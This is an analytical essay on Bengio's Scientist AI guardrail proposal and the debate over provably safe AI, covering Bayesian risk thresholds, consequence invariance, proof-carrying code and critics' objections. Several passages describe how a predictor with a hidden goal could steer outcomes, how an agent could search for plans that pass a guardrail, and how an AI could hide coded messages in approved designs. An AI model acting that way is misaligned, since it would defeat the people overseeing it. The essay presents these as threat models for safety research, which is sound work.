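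The essay's model for AI was a theoretical scientist who reads everything and never runs an experiment. Several theories fit almost any set of observations. An ideal scientist would keep all of them, give more weight to those that are simple and fit well, and answer each question with the weighted average of the theories' predictions. Bengio argued that this matters for safety because a neural network may learn only one of the many theories that fit the data, and a theory it leaves out may be the one that predicts a disaster.

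Bengio later revised the essay and split the system into two networks. The first, the AI Scientist, generates theories and has no goals. The second learns from the first to answer questions. Bengio calls it the AI Agent because asking it how to achieve a goal would produce a plan of action. So in the current version, Bengio already concedes that a good question-answerer can direct actions.

The first mathematical work followed in August 2024, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Because nobody can test an AI system on every possible request, Bengio (2024) proposed estimating the risk just before each action and rejecting the action if the risk is too high. He compares the calculation to a committee vote. Suppose 100 theories, drawn in proportion to their probability, each predict the chance that an action will cause harm. If 97 predict no harm and three predict a 90% chance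 of it, the average is 2.7%, and a system with a 1% limit would reject the action.

However, the average can understate the danger, because the real risk is 90% if one of the three pessimistic theories is true. Bengio therefore proved upper bounds on the true probability of harm that a computer could in principle estimate. Doing so would take a great deal of computing power, because it requires approximating the Bayesian posterior over all the theories.

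*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025) made the case for Scientist AI without equations. In it, Bengio and his co-authors gave the system two parts, a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. They wanted it to speed up science, check the actions of AI agents, and help people build superintelligent systems more safely. They called it non-agentic throughout, but two months later Bengio told an audience in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) that starting with a non-agentic system might be a path to building safe agents.

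Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, published a plain-language overview of Scientist AI in March 2026. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to a system). A kitchen scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. The researchers aim for a system with high intelligence, few affordances and no goals. The full formal argument came out in July 2026.

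### How the 2026 design works

The first step, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation, is to label text as claims or facts. Software would turn each piece of text into a statement that is definitely true, usually by recording who said it, where and when. For example, "Red is the best colour" is neither true nor false, so the software could rewrite it as "Yoshua Bengio said that red is the best colour", which is either true or false. The facts would include theorems, measurements and the outputs of computer programs. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers could decide what counts as fact for a whole database at a time, without checking each statement. The 2026 paper sets requirements for this software but does not supply a finished algorithm.

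The second step is to train the predictor to explain those records. It has to treat the truth of a claim as one possible reason somebody made it. Suppose a new drug has a 50% chance of working. If its manufacturer would announce success 95% of the time when the drug works and 90% when it does not, an announcement raises the probability that it works only to 51%. If independent researchers would report success 80% of the time when the drug works and 10% when it does not, one such report raises that probability to 89%. A system that merely imitated its training text would learn to repeat whichever claim appeared most often.

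A second component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help answer a question. The predictor gives the probability of each suggested statement, and the system can average over several sets of suggestions. The training objective reaches its minimum, zero, only when every answer equals the Bayesian posterior. Such a predictor can still be wrong, but Bengio and colleagues call it honest, meaning that its answers depend on the data and the prior and not on the effects those answers will have.

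The third step forbids anything in training that rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers once people use them. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. Developers may not even choose between two saved versions of the predictor by checking which one made better forecasts after release. They may, however, add later outcomes to the data for a new training run as ordinary observations.

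One of their examples shows why accuracy alone would not be enough. A marker on a number line takes one step left or right at a time. The predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and any announcement between 25% and 75% is accurate because it sets the actual probability. A predictor with the goal of keeping the marker near +10 could announce 75% whenever the marker was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. Every forecast would be accurate, and the marker would drift to +10 and stay near it.

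Consequence invariance rules this predictor out. Left and right are mirror images in the example, so a predictor that leans right at +5 must lean left by the same amount at −5, but one that steers towards +10 leans right at both. Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor that steers towards 0 still passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the symmetries available, and the team has not worked out how many there are in realistic cases. They also concede that it would be hard to check from a system's behaviour whether its training was consequence-invariant.

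### What the guardrail blocks

The last step is the guardrail, which uses the same predictor. Before the system releases an answer, ordinary program code queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The code converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α.

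Suppose the probability of harm is 0.02 if the system answers and 0.001 if it stays silent. The log-odds are −3.89 and −6.91, a difference of about 3.0, so a threshold of 2 blocks the answer. The same threshold treats other cases quite differently:

| Probability of harm if withheld | If released | Increase in log-odds | Result with a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 3.0 | Blocked |
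| 0.001 | 0.005 | 1.6 | Released |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.8 | Released |

The rule blocks the first answer, which adds 1.9 percentage points of risk, but allows the last, which adds 20. Log-odds measure relative increases when the harm is unlikely to begin with, so the rule is strict about new dangers and lenient where the risk is already high. A designer could choose a lower threshold, but it would also block more harmless answers.

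Small increases can also add up. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5 all pass the rule for single answers, but together they can raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, on the total increase over the whole period of use. They do not derive this limit from the rule for single answers. Whoever deploys the system has to show that the second limit holds, for example by fixing the total risk the system may add.

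People have to specify the harm, but they can use ordinary language, because Bengio doubts that anyone could define it formally. If a description has several plausible meanings, the predictor should consider all of them, which ought to make the guardrail more cautious.

### What the safety theorem proves

If training worked perfectly, the predictor would match the posterior, and the system would be safe as long as a guardrail based on the posterior kept the total risk below A_safe. Real training is always imperfect, and the worry is that the resulting predictor might have learned a hidden goal and be understating the risk the guardrail relies on it to estimate.

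Theorem 5.26 puts a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the log-odds of harm by more than A_safe even with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band. The theorem is

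Pr(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

and it holds at every step of training. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof takes three lines. Within each band the dangerous share cannot exceed C_bad × R_shell, by definition, so the average over all bands cannot exceed it either.

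Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is just algebra once one accepts the condition on C_bad. The safety argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot slowly damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous messages per user. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

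They present this estimate only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but the estimate depends entirely on that assumption. If one predictor in a hundred instead underestimated slow emotional manipulation in general, each of those predictors would make most of the 10,000 errors at once, and the dangerous share would be close to 1%. Neural networks often make systematic errors of this sort, which can arise without a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate could collapse if dangerous errors lie along directions in which the network can vary with little penalty.

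They expect C_bad to be small because of consequence invariance. Training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is a reasonable argument about deliberate steering but a weaker one about accidents. The formal condition requires only that C_bad be finite, so it could still be large. If R_shell were 10⁻¹² and C_bad were 10¹², the upper limit on the probability would be 1, which any probability satisfies.

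Nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding a lot of them would disprove the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if researchers found none, because dangerous predictors could be common enough to matter and still too rare for the search to find.

The proof also does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, tampering with the data, interactions between several predictors, or agents built on the predictor. It measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm, so it offers no protection against hazards missing from that estimate. LawZero announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), where it calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions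 and not an absolute guarantee.

Bengio made stronger claims in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He said the probability of a difficult and harmful outcome would be astronomically small, and put the level of safety against deceptive behaviour at roughly 99.999%, a figure that does not follow from the theorem.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can change the outcome it describes. Suppose someone asks a system whether a bank will fail this month. If the system announces a probability of 50% or more, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank's chance of failing is 95%. If it announces anything lower, the chance is 2%. Both 2% and 95% are accurate forecasts, and the system's choice between them affects whether the bank fails. Critics of oracles worried that a system could pursue a goal through choices like this without saying anything false.

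Bengio and colleagues answer by separating the forecast from the choice of what to announce. The predictor estimates how likely the bank would be to fail if the system announced a given figure, such as 95%, and each such estimate has one correct value. Program code that people can inspect, rather than the predictor, then picks among the accurate forecasts, and may pick the safer one. If bank failure is the specified harm and the risk would be 2% without an announcement, announcing 95% raises the log-odds of failure by 6.8, so the guardrail blocks the announcement.

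The idea draws partly on the work of Stuart Armstrong, who proposed with Xavier O'Rorke in 2017 that an oracle should learn only from occasions when nobody reads its answer, so that it could gain nothing by influencing the reader. Bengio's group similarly asks the predictor about hypothetical announcements. But Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring the predictor evaluates such hypotheticals accurately is an open problem. The training data contain few examples of what happens when a highly trusted AI makes a public forecast, and they contain none involving this system before it exists.

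So the reply deals with the incentive better than with the accuracy. It also leaves someone to make a political decision. Choosing the forecast that saves the bank is easy, but if voters in a close election follow the forecast, a program that picked the "safer" winner would have remarkable power over the result.

### Whether the predictor reports what it knows

A model may represent the truth internally and still output something else. Christiano and two colleagues described this problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A language model learns to produce what a person would write, so it may repeat a human mistake even when it represents the right answer internally. Developers cannot easily train this away because they have no record of what the model represents internally to compare with its output.

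Bengio's answer is to ask the system whether a claim is true rather than what someone would say about it. Today's models learn only what people say, so every question to them is in effect about what someone would say. Scientist AI would learn the difference between "someone said X" and "X" from the start, which is the main purpose of the verified facts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it hardly matters whether a theorem is relevant to psychology, because theorems are included to teach the system a way of talking about reality that people can then use for psychology too. The Explainer also reasons in plain language, and the predictor checks each step, so an argument that only looks convincing should lead to worse predictions and a higher training loss.

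This might not work, for a reason close to the original ELK problem. The factual form could come to mean either "X is true" or "careful people would accept X after checking". Both meanings fit all the verified facts in the training data, because people have checked them. They differ when the system has correct information about something people would get wrong, which is when an honest answer matters most.

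Bengio and colleagues reply that the meaning of a statement also depends on everything it helps to explain. The truth about a drug explains patients' recoveries, laboratory results and what doctors say in several languages, while a distorted meaning would need extra complications to fit all of that. They list this as an assumption to test, for example by checking that answers stay the same under translation and paraphrase. Those tests would catch a predictor that gave inconsistent answers, but not one that consistently reported what careful people would conclude, since those conclusions would also stay the same across languages and wordings.

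Bengio and his colleagues do not claim to have solved eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The network may hold beliefs that it cannot put into words, and Bengio promises honest answers only to questions that people can ask in ordinary language. He argues that the theorem makes a full solution unnecessary, because a network hiding something dangerous would still have to mislead the guardrail repeatedly. His argument therefore depends on whether R_shell is small.

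### When the Bayesian assumptions fail

A real system can only approximate the posterior, so the proofs of accuracy describe what happens as data and computing power grow. They assume that at least one of the theories under consideration is a correct model of the world, that the data are informative enough to identify it, and that future events follow the same causal laws as past ones.

Bengio and colleagues defend the assumption about the correct model by allowing any theory that someone could write in words, mathematics or code, which includes every known scientific theory. This makes the search enormous and raises the question of how close a trained network would get to the posterior in practice. They propose leaving a margin for error. If the predictor's estimate is usually within 0.01 of the posterior, and the highest acceptable risk is 0.03, the system should release an answer only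 when the estimate is below 0.02. It should not answer when it cannot tell how large its error is.

A margin works for ordinary questions because, under the accuracy result, confident mistakes become rare among the questions people are likely to ask. A few can remain, though, and an attacker, or an agent trying to get past the guardrail, would look for those.

Even a perfect calculation could give a bad answer if the prior is bad. The designers need the prior to be neutral, favouring simple theories without favouring any outcome. Russell's proposal had a similar requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about inferring preferences from behaviour is a problem here too, because a guardrail that is wrong about what people value will also be wrong about what harms them. Scientist AI would also have people's statements about what they want, which helps, but it would have to estimate how reliable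 those statements are.

The guarantee also requires developers to start from a network with random weights. Bengio's first guardrails will probably come from adjusting existing language models, which is far cheaper, and he acknowledges that the mathematics does not apply to guardrails made this way. He thinks they will probably be fine anyway. He may be right, but trust in these early versions will then have to rest on experiments, as it does for the methods he calls a game of cat and mouse.

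### Capability and time

Branwen's argument that agents learn better has a sound basis. A system that only reads can find that people who take a vitamin live longer, but it may be unable to determine whether the vitamin helps or whether healthy people are more likely to buy it. An experiment would settle the question, but Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that Scientist AI would not run one. If two theories fit all past data equally well, the system would average their predictions.

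Bengio replies that the system could read about experiments other people have run, and learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. He adds that a good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reveal, and so recommend the most useful one to a human scientist. He even expects Scientist AI to outperform current models of the same size, because it would look for causes, which stay the same when circumstances change, and because it would have to break its arguments into steps that can turn out to be wrong.

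Wiblin doubted that the method would produce more capable models, saying that if it did, one would expect companies to be investing in it already. Bengio answered that they were too busy competing to consider a different approach, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. Neither point is evidence that the system would be more capable, and LawZero's experiments are at an early stage. Wiblin also estimated that a guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double the computing bill. Bengio broadly agreed, but thought a specialised guardrail could be smaller.

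The system may also arrive too late. Bengio said in the spring of 2026 that the agent might take years rather than months, and that a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. He plans to have something useful ready at any point, starting with an adjusted language model that serves as a guardrail, followed by better versions as time and money allow. An early guardrail could reduce the risk a little and allow more time to develop the later versions.

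Wiblin argued for working on current methods instead. If patching today's models cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, it does four times as much good as a perfect method that removes the last 10%. Bengio replied that people should do both, since his programme would cost a small fraction of what companies spend. He then only has to show that the chance of Scientist AI arriving in time is worth the money, even if it is unlikely to. This is a good argument for funding LawZero, but it gives a researcher who is already making progress on language models much less reason to switch.

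### From predictor to agent

In the interview, recorded in April 2026, Wiblin described the old criticism that an oracle is too easy to turn into an agent, and asked whether Bengio now meant to turn one into an agent while keeping it safe. Bengio said yes. In the same exchange, he said he regretted having stressed the non-agentic predictor, because the world demands agents.

For each possible action, the agent would query the predictor for the probability that the action would achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal, and choose accordingly. No part of it would learn by reinforcement learning, which Bengio had once called evil on a slide for a meeting of reinforcement learning researchers.

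A guardrail that rarely errs can still fail, because an agent searches through many plans. If the guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous plan in a thousand, it stops a single dangerous plan 99.9% of the time. But an agent that looks through 10,000 dangerous plans for one that scores well can expect to find about ten that get through. Bengio accepts that no guardrail would hold against a determined opponent that is separate from it. He proposes using one network as both agent and guardrail and training the two together, so that the agent never learns to exploit areas where the guardrail is unreliable. The network would also estimate its own error and reject actions when that error might be large.

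This is a sensible response to the problem, though it depends on the network knowing where it is likely to be wrong. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee does not strictly need this, because the same kind of mathematics covers the agent. The paper that followed in July does not prove this. Bengio and colleagues leave agents for later work, and warn that training the predictor on the results of its own actions would reintroduce the pressure they designed the system to avoid. A useful agent has to learn from its mistakes, so they will need a way to allow this between training runs without gradually selecting for predictors that get results.

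Bengio has conceded the critics' main point about tool AI. The claim in 2023 was that people could have most of the benefits of AI without building agents. He now expects to build one, because customers want agents and a pure predictor cannot do everything. He had mentioned the possibility by April 2025, so this was not a sudden reversal. But readers had good grounds for taking "non-agentic" to be the whole proposal, since a month before the interview LawZero was still describing a system that would never run an experiment.

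He has not conceded that an agent built this way would be as dangerous as any other. Its goal would be stated in a request that people can read, and the network that judges its plans would have been trained without any reward for results. Today's agents have neither feature. If the joint training works, it will show that oracles are worth building even though they become agents, as the critics said they would. For now, he has a proof about the predictor that relies on strong assumptions, but only a plan for the agent.

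## Provably safe AI: the claims and the objections

Bengio hopes to make harm very unlikely, and relies on a trained network to judge what would be harmful. Tegmark and Omohundro want a mathematical proof that a system cannot do what people have forbidden. Most of their critics accept that programmers can prove useful things about a program, but doubt that anyone can prove much about its effects on the outside world.

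### What a proof about a program can cover

Suppose a program receives messages over the internet, stores each one in a space of 64 bytes and forwards it to other computers. If it writes a longer message into that space, the extra bytes spill into neighbouring memory, where an attacker may be able to use them to take over the machine. Programmers call this a buffer overflow.

The specification is a single line requiring that the program write at most 64 bytes for every possible message. If the program cuts each message to 64 bytes before storing it, the proof is short too. A message of 64 bytes or fewer already fits, and the program shortens any longer one to 64 bytes. Testing every message would be impossible in practice, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible messages of 100 bytes alone. To write the proof, a programmer needs only the program and the exact rules of the programming language.

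Now suppose the programmer wants to prove that the same program can harm no other system on the internet. An old server somewhere may crash on any message dated 29 February, and that server may control a hospital's refrigerators. Forwarding such a message could ruin the hospital's medicines, even though the program has no flaw and the message is harmless to every other computer. To rule out every case like this, a proof would need an accurate description of the code on every machine the message could reach, and of whatever those machines control. Nobody has such a description, and the owners keep much of the code secret. Without one, the programmer cannot define "harm" and so cannot even state the claim precisely.

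The 2023 proposal contains both sorts of claim. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which resembles the overflow claim. But they also want AI systems for designing biological molecules to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, which resembles the internet claim, with the human body in place of the servers.

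### Programs that carry proofs and hardware that checks them

Proof-carrying code, meaning a program that comes with a proof of its properties, goes back to a 1998 thesis by the computer scientist George Necula. Necula had fairly modest properties in mind, such as never confusing one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can extend the method much further, because it can find proofs too complex for people.

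People would still control the specification, but AI would help them spot gaps in it. Finding a proof means searching through strings of symbols, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the proof's length, so splitting a proof into parts makes the search much shorter. With two possible symbols at each position, a 40-symbol proof has about 1.1 trillion candidates, while two separate 20-symbol proofs have about 2.1 million in total. AI systems have become far better at this kind of search since 2023, and critics dispute this part of the plan least.

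Tegmark and Omohundro call the hardware that checks these proofs "provably compliant hardware". They extend the idea to other machines through "provable contracts", rules that a secure chip enforces before a device can act. The chip would check each request before a drone took off or a DNA synthesiser started assembling DNA. Sensors would detect tampering, and the chip would erase its secret keys if somebody tried to open it. Nuclear weapons and dangerous biology laboratories would get this protection first, followed by the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make those processors.

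Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Under their plan, the group would have to get past the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones, each of which would require its own proof. They compare this to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically. This would work only if nearly everyone used such hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global industry standard, but a government that wanted unrestricted chips could presumably still make them.

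### Turning a network's knowledge into code

Neural networks learn better than any software people know how to write. Tegmark and Omohundro attribute this to the fact that training can calculate which small changes to a network's weights will help, whereas a small change to an ordinary program usually just breaks it. Because this advantage matters only during training, they propose to train a network, extract what it has learned, and run the extracted program in its place. They expect no loss of performance.

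The network might write down its own knowledge, much as a physicist writes down the law for a falling object. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this may take human-level intelligence, in which case the dangerous system would exist before the safe one. Alternatively, a second AI could analyse the network's weights, automating the work of today's interpretability researchers. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest testing this by training a network to sort lists and checking whether a tool can recover Quicksort, a standard sorting method, from its weights.

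Sorting is an easy case, because people already know short programs for it and can say exactly what a sorted list is. People can also recognise a friend's face, but nobody can write down how they do it. If a network recognises faces using millions of small regularities, the extracted program may be as hard to understand as the network was. There would also be no formal specification of the friend's face to check the program against. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that people will be able to extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as networks become more intelligent. If so, the most capable systems would also be the easiest to control.

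### Whether it is the only path

In the title of their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro claim that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly any task). They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this, and because a computer has a finite number of possible states, they conclude that if no proof of a computer's safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, which a powerful hostile AI may well find.

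This is correct for the forwarding program, since either there is a proof that it never overflows or some message makes it overflow. But a system can be safe without anyone being able to find the proof. One kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, and a proof that had to go through them one at a time could never be completed. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, but answer that people without a proof would have to rely on evidence, which a hostile AI could fake. Even a superintelligence, they argue, cannot produce a valid proof of something false.

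In the abstract, they call their approach the only one that guarantees control, which is almost true by definition if only a proof counts as a guarantee. Later they make the much bigger claim that it is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. That claim requires that every unproven system will eventually meet an attacker who can break it.

The argument also assumes that the mathematical description of the computer leaves nothing out. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves mention an attack that hides a tiny capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logic would not cover the capacitor, so they want proofs about the physical chip as well. Those proofs require a model of part of the outside world, which was the difficulty with the internet claim.

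### The 2024 restatement

In May 2024 all four late-career entrants co-authored a broader and more cautious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). It defines a family of approaches that includes earlier work by Russell, by Bengio, and by Tegmark and Omohundro. Each approach has a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

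The world model needs to include little more than the computer's memory for the overflow claim, but it has to include the internet for the internet claim.

Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a weaker guarantee than Tegmark and Omohundro wanted in their 2023 plan. The strongest option is a proof that the system always meets the specification. The guarantee may instead be a proof that the probability of a violation stays below some limit, such as one in a million, or only an estimate of such a limit, which would become correct if the computer ran for long enough. They allow estimates partly for cases in which nobody can define the harm formally. Bengio's work on estimating risk from the Bayesian posterior fits here, but would not have fitted the 2023 plan.

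The new paper also drops the claim that its approach is the only path. Ben Goldhaber, one of its 17 authors, later quoted a passage in which the group accepts that researchers might get equally good guarantees by extracting readable rules of behaviour from a neural network. He quoted it in the discussion below *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 list of research projects he wrote with Omohundro.

The group does reject relying on tests alone. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A driverless car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once in a million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, and then the figure no longer holds. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and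 that better theory eventually cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers work with measured materials and generous safety margins, and few bridges have to withstand an intelligent attacker.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson argued against the world model in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, quotes and answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Dickson gives the example of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that bugs in the code would not make its software fail, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software from running. Dickson argues that guarantees about AI will likewise apply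 only to a simplified picture of the world, and that they would require very detailed data about the world's starting state and hold only for short periods.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a similar objection. He maintained Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. He attended the workshop where the group drafted the 2024 paper but turned down an offer to co-author it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He says he likes formal verification but objects to overclaiming.

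Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50, without giving its value. If every statement in the model is true, whatever follows from those statements is also true of the world, however much the model leaves out. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. They can build one without complete data about the starting state, and sometimes without fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most people. Ammann admits that this approximation had no certified limit on its error. She would add a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a safer backup if they diverge.

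This is a good answer to the demand for complete data, but a cautious model can be true and still be useless. Omohundro gives an example in the discussion below his list with Goldhaber. If a computer is given only that x is between 0 and 1, and treats the two x's in x − x as unrelated, it will calculate that the result lies between −1 and 1. That is true, but the result is always 0. Over a long calculation the range can grow until it excludes nothing. If each step doubles it, thirty steps make it about a billion times wider. Omohundro points out that mathematicians have many ways of narrowing such ranges, and he expects AI to get better at it.

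The internet claim has the same problem in an extreme form. Nobody knows what every server does, so a cautious model has to include the possibility that any message could crash one of them, and the only program anyone could then prove safe would be one that never sends messages.

Hatfield-Dodds does not believe it is feasible to build models that are both cautious and useful for the problems that matter. In a comment below Ammann's response, he called the agenda vaporware (a product that has been announced but does not exist) and asked to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA, a British government research agency, was already funding several projects. Hatfield-Dodds also said that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions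 do, and a monitor can check those assumptions. But he has a point about the word "guaranteed", which few readers would take to mean "guaranteed if our model is right".

### From safe DNA to a list of safe DNA

The sharpest exchange was about DNA synthesis. Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for proof that whatever a DNA synthesiser makes is safe for humans. He said this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dickson similarly argued that nobody could predict how harmful a new virus would be without simulating an entire human body.

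Omohundro replied, in a comment below Ammann's response, that he and Tegmark had never proposed a system that works out which sequences are safe. He said a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that an AI could not make the machine produce any others. The critics had some reason for their reading, since the 2023 paper describes design software that would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans" and does not mention a list in that passage.

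The list makes the DNA claim much more like the overflow claim, because the proof has to describe the machine and the ways someone might tamper with it, but not the human body. The board has to do the biology instead. A researcher with a new sequence would have to wait for the board's approval, and most research in the field involves new sequences. Hatfield-Dodds had already challenged readers of Goldhaber and Omohundro's list to specify safety for a biology laboratory in a way that blocks dangerous outcomes but not the work of the biologist Kevin Esvelt.

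Ammann defends a more ambitious version. A virus has to get into human cells to infect anyone. Software could pair every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether each pair would let the virus in. Each simulation would cover a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius, rather than a whole body. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus cannot infect people. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. She says the scheme is too hard for current technology.

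Her idea shows that a proof sometimes needs only a far smaller model than critics assume. But it covers only infection, so a sequence that makes a harmless bacterium produce a toxin would need a separate rule. Somebody has to think of each danger before they can write a rule against it.

The claims in these disputes differ mainly in how much of the world the proof has to describe:

| Claim | What the proof has to describe |
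|---|---|
| The program never overflows its buffer | The program and its programming language |
| The DNA synthesiser makes only listed sequences | The machine, its software and ways of tampering with it |
| A new virus cannot enter human cells | The virus's proteins and those on human cells |
| A DNA sequence cannot harm anyone | Human biology, and everything people might do with the sequence |
| The program harms no other system on the internet | Every system it could reach |

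### Checking the answer instead of the network

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that nobody can verify the neural networks themselves. Even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic does not cover the network as it actually runs.

Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, but say that their plans do not depend on it. Omohundro would put a gatekeeper between the network and the world. The network may reason in any way, but it must submit each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification, and the gatekeeper blocks any solution without a valid proof. Omohundro replies to sceptics more generally that although much existing software is impossible to verify, engineers should design new systems so that people can verify them.

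Ammann describes a design that would make the proofs even easier. An advanced AI might run an electricity grid, with a simple, trusted controller as a backup. The proof would only have to show that the backup could still bring the grid to safety after the next couple of steps, not that the AI's plan is safe for ever. The system would hand over control before the backup lost that ability. This largely answers Dickson's point about short periods, at least for a grid. It would not help with a virus that has already left the laboratory, because no backup could recover from that.

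A hostile AI might still hide something in an answer that passes the check, such as a coded message in the details of an engineering design. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only between giving the answer and refusing, which conveys at most one bit of information. That would work for a sum, which has one correct answer, but most engineering problems have many acceptable solutions. If a million designs would do, the AI's choice among them can carry about 20 bits. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, Ammann would accept an upper limit on the number of bits. A commenter asked how much economically valuable work the AI could still do under such rules, and how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology.

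Ammann says her approach is unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety, and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and some research and development. This leaves out most of what people now use language models for. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood domains when asked whether the plan is feasible, and about the urgent need for guarantees on advanced AI when asked why it matters. He conceded that different people often made the two arguments. The complaint is still fair, and Ammann's best answer is that narrow uses could protect a great deal, since an AI that escapes control can do less damage if it cannot break into anything.

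### Competition and defence in depth

Companies would also have to want such systems. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Where it can, he would happily use it, but people would still need another way to make the remaining systems safe. He also repeats the old objection that a simple loop is enough to turn tool AI into an agent.

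Omohundro answers that an AI that accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. This seems too optimistic, because someone who asks for a kind letter to a grieving friend wants something quite definite but could not state it formally. He is more convincing about misuse. He says that small models that run on a phone may soon be able to do harm, and that governments cannot control phones as they might control a few enormous data centres. He therefore wants infrastructure that can withstand a hostile AI, whoever is running it.

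Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, favours a different overall strategy, defence in depth. In *Full-Stack AI Safety*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argues for combining several imperfect protections so that one may catch what another misses. If three independent protections each miss one attack in ten, only one attack in a thousand gets past all of them. FAR.AI works on detecting lies by AI systems, on interpretability, and on attacking existing defences to find their weaknesses.

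Gleave's strategy can start with the systems that companies already have, and it is a direct alternative to the view that only proof is good enough. Its weakness is the assumption that the layers fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same calculation for backup sensors in a car, and note that it requires the sensors' failures to be unrelated. A clever attacker would look for an attack that beats all three layers at once. Tegmark and Omohundro can fairly say that adding layers does not settle how the defences would fare against a superintelligence. But a verified component could be one of the layers, so people who doubt that proof is enough can still want some components verified.

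### A bet about a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested designing a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach, and offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of ten to one, that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, saying he was not into betting and had claimed only that such projects should happen. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

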